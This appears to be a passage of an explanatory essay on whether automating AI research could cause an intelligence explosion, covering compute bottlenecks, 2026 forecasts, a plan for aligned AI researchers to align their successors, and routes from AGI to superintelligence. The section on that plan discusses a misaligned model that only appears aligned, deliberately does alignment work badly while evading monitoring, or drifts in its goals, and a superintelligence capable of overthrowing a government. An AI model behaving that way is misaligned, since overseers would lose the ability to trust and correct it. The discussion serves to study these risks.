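Much of the debate since the paper appeared has been about its first simplification. If AI research needs large experiments, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that the effect depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by choosing their experiments better. If they can, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If they can't, a fixed stock of chips limits the amount of useful research, however many researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI.

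In a case between these two, compute and labour each have a constant share in producing research. If each share were one half, r would have to exceed 2.

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu looked at spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and a value above 1 suggests that compute and researchers can replace each other. But frontier models also grew over this period, so experiments near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

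Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They use only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The dispute is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Automated researchers could escape the limit if they kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale tests, but being good at it without improving would not be enough.

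Chips can also run short in several places. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* distinguishes the compute for experiments from the compute that runs the AI researchers and the compute that trains the next model. Until automation is complete, people are a limit too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* gives a formula for the most that unlimited compute could achieve while humans still have to do some of the tasks. By this formula, research could still speed up a lot before AI can do every task. If AI can do half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research capacity can rise to at most four times what people could manage alone. If AI can do 90%, the limit is 100 times.

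The second simplification, the fixed stock of chips, matters at least as much. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can then explode even if software research alone could not sustain the acceleration, because the feedback loops add up. A simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

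Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. The loops with higher odds are probably also slower, because they require building factories. A low value of r would therefore make a very sudden explosion less likely, but would not rule out one that took several years.

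### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI researcher Matthew Guzdial was among the sceptics in TechCrunch's April 2025 article about the paper. Best of AI lists recursive improvement among the things they doubted. There was little evidence of such improvement at the time. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. By November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

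The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in even their most aggressive forecast three months earlier. They now think a company will probably have automated researchers able to replace all its human ones sometime in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which would roughly meet the 2023 standard for superintelligence. In one of the simple models they consulted, again by Davidson, superintelligence is about a year away if software progress alone can sustain an explosion.

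Erdil, who led the work behind the estimates of r and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years. He defined this as a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on roughly fixed chips and data, and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at over 50%. Erdil, who speaks for himself and not the company, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. His timelines were longer in April 2025, at 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

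The 1.7-fold speed-up doesn't settle this disagreement. Even if r is below 1, AI can accelerate research for a while by taking over more of the tasks. Once it does all of them, further acceleration depends on r and the supply of chips. So the new evidence is a good reason to expect automated research sooner, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the debate, has changed his mind about both. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development (Patel, 2026)*, he predicts that automation will fit so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

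### Leaving superintelligence to aligned successors

Shah and colleagues leave the risks of superintelligence itself for later work. They argue that it would have abilities nobody can yet foresee, and that safeguards are much easier to design once you know how an ability arises. For the same reason, they set aside AI that edits its own weights and AI that learns so powerfully while it works that its goals change. They thought the models of early 2025 were too weak at learning while they worked for this last problem to arise soon, but advised researchers to keep checking.

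Putting off a problem is reasonable if you will see it coming and have time to act. Shah and colleagues rely on approximate continuity for the warning and on what they call bootstrapping for the time to act. They expect that automated researchers may make human researchers obsolete before superintelligence arrives. People would align the first of these systems, getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. That system would then help align its successor, doing the job better than people could, and each successor would do the same for the next, up to superintelligence.

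The plan has two lines of defence: training an aligned model, and containing a model that turns out to be misaligned by monitoring it and limiting its access. Only the first makes bootstrapping possible. Containment might stop a misaligned model from attacking a power grid, but it can't make the model do its best work on aligning the next one. It may not even reveal that the model is deliberately doing that work badly, because novel research is hard to check.

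So the plan fails if the first automated researcher only appears to be aligned. It could also fail gradually. If each of ten successive handovers had an independent 95% chance of preserving the right goals, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Later systems might be better at preserving those goals, which would improve the odds, but a system whose goals had already drifted would have no reason to correct the error.

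Safety research might also fall behind. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as writing code for experiments and assembling datasets. They don't know whether this will last. One reason to doubt it is that researchers can usually measure a model's capabilities with a test score, but nobody has an equally good score for whether a model is honest. A large jump in ability would also remove the warning that the whole approach depends on. Shah and colleagues say this could happen if outsiders discovered a technique that gets far more out of a model already on sale, giving its users abilities that the developer had never tested.

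Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an automated researcher of the kind they expect in 2027. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI to find a solution during the explosion. This is much like the hope behind bootstrapping, but with far less time to get the first step right. If a developer found that it could not trust its automated researchers, it would have to slow down while people did the alignment work.

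## The 2026 report on four routes from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* assumes that somebody solves alignment well enough. Genewein and colleagues make this working assumption so that they can concentrate on the technology, but they warn against underestimating the problem. They add that a failure to solve it could slow AI down.

The paper came out in June 2026 and was last revised on 11 November. It gives no date for superintelligence (ASI) and says only that its arrival within the next decade or two can't easily be dismissed. It describes four routes from an AGI of median human ability to an ASI that outperforms whole research fields, and the obstacles along them. The November version adds the difficulty of evaluating work that is better than any human's to those obstacles. It also says that today's AI systems already speed up AI research to some degree, whereas the June version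 said only that AI was unlikely to fail to do so.

### Tenfold growth a year

All four routes depend on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three annual rates:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10 to be conservative. Tenfold growth every year compounds to a factor of ten billion over a decade. Without the rounding, the factor would be about 32 billion, which shows how sensitive such figures are to the assumed annual rate.

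The hardware rate is the most secure of the three because six decades of data support it. The rate for algorithms is harder to measure. The paper also cites an estimate of 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and doubling an annual rate multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand. Growth in spending is the least likely to last. At 2.5-fold a year, spending would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, so an industry that began by spending $100 billion a year would be spending over $900 trillion, several times what the world economy produces. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Over a decade that is 3.4 million-fold, about 3,000 times less than ten-billion-fold.

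Ten times the effective compute doesn't necessarily mean ten times the ability. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score, such as that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. A gain in efficiency therefore means that an existing ability takes less compute to reach, which is little evidence of new abilities. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability also grows tenfold if it rises in proportion to compute, but advances only one step if each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can yet settle which relationship holds.

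### Bigger models and new designs

The most familiar route is scaling, which means training larger models on more data and letting them compute for longer before they answer. It is the only route with a track record that forecasters can extrapolate. The main uncertainty is whether further scaling will produce new kinds of ability.

In theory, a program can approximate AIXI, the ideal agent of Legg and Hutter's theory, by brute-force search, and it improves as it gets more computing power. In practice, the compute it needs grows so fast that the method is useless. Even the best chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations and owe much of their strength to choosing those well. Letting a current model think for longer also stops helping fairly soon, and Genewein and colleagues don't expect this technique in its present form to turn an AGI into an ASI.

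If scaling stalls, progress could come from a new paradigm, meaning a design or training method that differs sharply from today's. Candidates include memory without a fixed limit and internal models of the world that let an agent test a plan before acting on it. Both would help with weaknesses that Hassabis has complained about. Nobody can say when such a breakthrough will come or how much computing power it will need. A better design may also go unnoticed for years because its advantage may appear only at large scale. Reaching that scale is expensive when existing chips and software suit the old design.

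### Would a hundred million copies be a superintelligence?

The third route is for many copies of an AGI to work together. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such copies could form companies, research institutes or markets whose collective ability far exceeds that of any member. If individual models stopped improving at the human level but effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company that could run 1,000 copies at first could run 100 million after five years, or a million at a hundred times the speed.

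A million fast copies would do 100 million person-years of work in a year, far more than the roughly 200,000 that the group of experts in the paper's definition of ASI does in ten years. But an AGI in this paper has only median human ability at most tasks, so the copies would be less capable than the experts at those tasks. A million people who can't follow general relativity will not discover it by working together. The first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, which narrows the gap in ability but doesn't close it.

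Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a million copies estimate some quantity and average their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent estimates. If the correlation is 0.5, it is only about as accurate as the average of two.

Adding agents helps much more when a problem splits into parts that are easy to check. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Together, that is about 880,000 hours of work, or as much as one person does in about 440 years. A computer can check a proof, so an agent's mistakes need not mislead the others. This is impressive evidence for the collective route, though it is unclear how much of the idea was the agents' own. The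 mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

So millions of fast copies would plausibly already be superhuman at mathematics and much of programming. ASI must also be superhuman at foreign policy, where a mistake may not come to light for years, and it is much less clear that the copies would be. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to find "multi-agent scaling laws", which would show how a group's ability grows with its size and for which tasks. Without these laws, we can infer from the number of copies how much work they can do, but very little about how hard a problem they can solve.

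### Three ways for AI to improve AI

The last route is recursive improvement. The revised paper divides it into three mechanisms and compares each to a way humans became more capable.

AI can improve the code and design of its successors and the chips they run on. The paper compares this to genetic evolution, except that an AI could rewrite its own blueprint deliberately and quickly.

It can also produce better data, as people do when they leave books and tools to the next generation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the classic example. Its network picked out promising moves, a search improved on them, and the network then trained on the results. Repeating this made AlphaZero superhuman without any change to its design.

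The third mechanism is division of labour. Specialists can do the same work with less computing power, which frees computing power for more copies and further specialisation. The paper's example is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. This mechanism has the least evidence in AI. Today's "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions, and much of the gain comes from working in parallel.

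It is very uncertain how far any of these loops would go. AlphaZero's improvement levelled off, and models that train repeatedly on their own output can get worse. There is no earlier case of recursive improvement in general AI on which to base a forecast.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) has the best recent figures. OpenAI estimated that, of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

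A doubling in seven months does not mean that research went twice as fast. If such tasks made up all of research and AI did its share instantly, AI would have made research 1.3 times as fast in March, when people still had 77% of the work to do, and 1.9 times as fast in October, when they had 54%. The true effect could be smaller, since people have to check the results and wait for experiments. It could be larger, because agents help with tasks they can't finish alone and make it worth trying things nobody would have had time for.

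The figures also leave out the choice of what to work on, which may be the hardest part to automate. Researchers decide which tasks to give the AI, and if they got better at picking suitable ones between March and October, that accounts for some of the rise. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated compute, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress, so the factor of 3 in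 the effective-compute estimate may be too low.

This favors the recursive route, because automated researchers can improve algorithms without waiting for new factories. But it doesn't show that AI made the improvements. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a model that takes little compute to train may have required a great many experiments to design. Like the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, these figures don't show whether research will keep accelerating once people are no longer involved.

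### Seven obstacles

| Obstacle | Why it could slow AI down | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human text may run out later this decade | Simulations, agents' own experience, and answers that models improve by thinking for longer |
| Money and physical resources | Scaling needs ever more chips and energy, and moving data between chips can become the slowest step | AI's earnings could pay for expansion, and better algorithms need less hardware |
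| Limits of neural networks | Models invent facts, follow malicious instructions hidden in text and struggle to keep learning | Developers have reduced many such faults by adding to the present design |
| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more researchers than the last | Companies can copy artificial researchers |
| Dependence on human concepts | Models may only recombine ideas that people have already had | AI could form new concepts through experiments, and groups may exceed their members |
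| Evaluation | Nobody has a general test for superhuman work | Contests, automatically generated problems and computer-checked proofs |
| Deliberate slowdown | Companies or governments may hold back for safety | Competitors have reasons to carry on |

The strongest counterargument answers the objection that research is getting harder. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this growth includes higher spending. On a constant budget it would take nearly two years, which is still much faster than training people.

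The argument about human concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors. He argues that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would almost certainly not arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Hassabis's 1911 test is much easier, because by then physicists had both, along with special relativity. But no person taught only pre-Newtonian science would have arrived at general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, and they had telescopes and laboratories. Lerchner's example is a good reason to think that new concepts need contact with the physical world, but it gives little support to the idea that only humans can form them.

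### Judging superhuman work

Recursive improvement needs a way to tell whether a change made the AI better. An automated laboratory tries many changes, tests them and keeps the ones that score best, so it improves whatever the test measures.

If the AI tries 1,000 changes that do nothing, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will look about 3.2 points better by luck. Repeating the test would expose this, but not a flaw in the test itself. If the test favours long and confident answers, the AI's answers will become longer and more confident each round, and repeating the test will still show an improvement. In an ordinary laboratory, somebody eventually reads the answers and notices, but that safeguard fails once the work is too advanced for people to judge.

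Human exams don't help at that level either, because two systems that both get full marks may differ enormously in ability. Chess avoids the problem because the rules decide who won. Genewein and colleagues suggest extending this to other contests between AIs, but a contest only shows which AI is better, and most useful work isn't a contest. Another idea is to have one AI set problems for others, which works well if the answers are easy to check.

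A third proposal is to test how briefly a system can describe a body of data, since finding a short description means finding the patterns in it. SuperARC, a recent benchmark, generates puzzles of this kind at chosen levels of complexity. Such tests can measure performance beyond the human level, but a patient couldn't use a high score to judge whether to trust the system's medical advice. Measuring AI's effect on economic output comes closer to what people care about, but the results arrive slowly, and many other factors also affect output.

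Checking work is often easier than doing it, so people could judge some work they could not have produced. AI could help by breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the system it reviews, and a copy of that system very probably will. This makes evaluation a more serious obstacle than data or money, since buying more chips doesn't solve it. It probably won't stop AI from becoming far superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, AI might improve more slowly, or appear to improve when it hasn't.

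### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of research. If a fifth of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, infinitely fast researchers would still need a fifth of the original time to finish it, or half if waiting takes up half the time.

Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel, choosing them better or replacing them with simulations. AlphaFold 2 takes minutes to predict a protein structure that could take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and many fields have no such collection. Running experiments in parallel doesn't always help either. Watching a thousand mice for a month doesn't show what a drug does to a mouse after two years. The paper adds that nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely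 enough over long periods.

AI research is better placed because its experiments run on computers, but it still isn't "armchair science", in the paper's phrase. Researchers have to wait for training runs, and an AI could become superhuman at designing algorithms before its first new chip factory is built.

The paper's definition of ASI suggests that an ASI would do the work of its expert group in perhaps a tenth of the time, but no intelligence can complete a ten-year follow-up of patients in one year. An ASI might find an early sign that predicts the result, but somebody would have to confirm that the sign was reliable. A system could be far better than any human institution at medical research and still miss the suggested speed, so the definition's "virtually all tasks" has to allow for such exceptions.

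### The case for slower change

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement to keep accelerating for a long time, and that supporters of the hypothesis have not given enough evidence that it will. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, physical resources are finite, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

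Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth to level off in an S-shaped curve, as it does in other finite systems, but say that nobody knows when. Thorstad's argument is much stronger against an endless explosion than against superintelligence, because growth can level off far above human level. Chess fits both views, since ratings rose fairly steadily while computing power grew exponentially, and the programs still became far better than any human player.

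In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations had to change how they worked. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to reorganise their buildings and production lines around it. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may follow this pattern, but they consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on the pace of research.

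This reply is fair for AI development, because an AI company can use its own product the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a better guide to how quickly the rest of the economy will change. It also matters for ASI in the full sense, because much of what experts know about running a hospital or a factory isn't written down. An AI may have to learn it on the job, and can do so only as fast as organisations adopt it.

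People could also choose to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Even if every laboratory paused training, superintelligence would be delayed by less than the length of the pause if chip factories kept running, because the laboratories would resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped.
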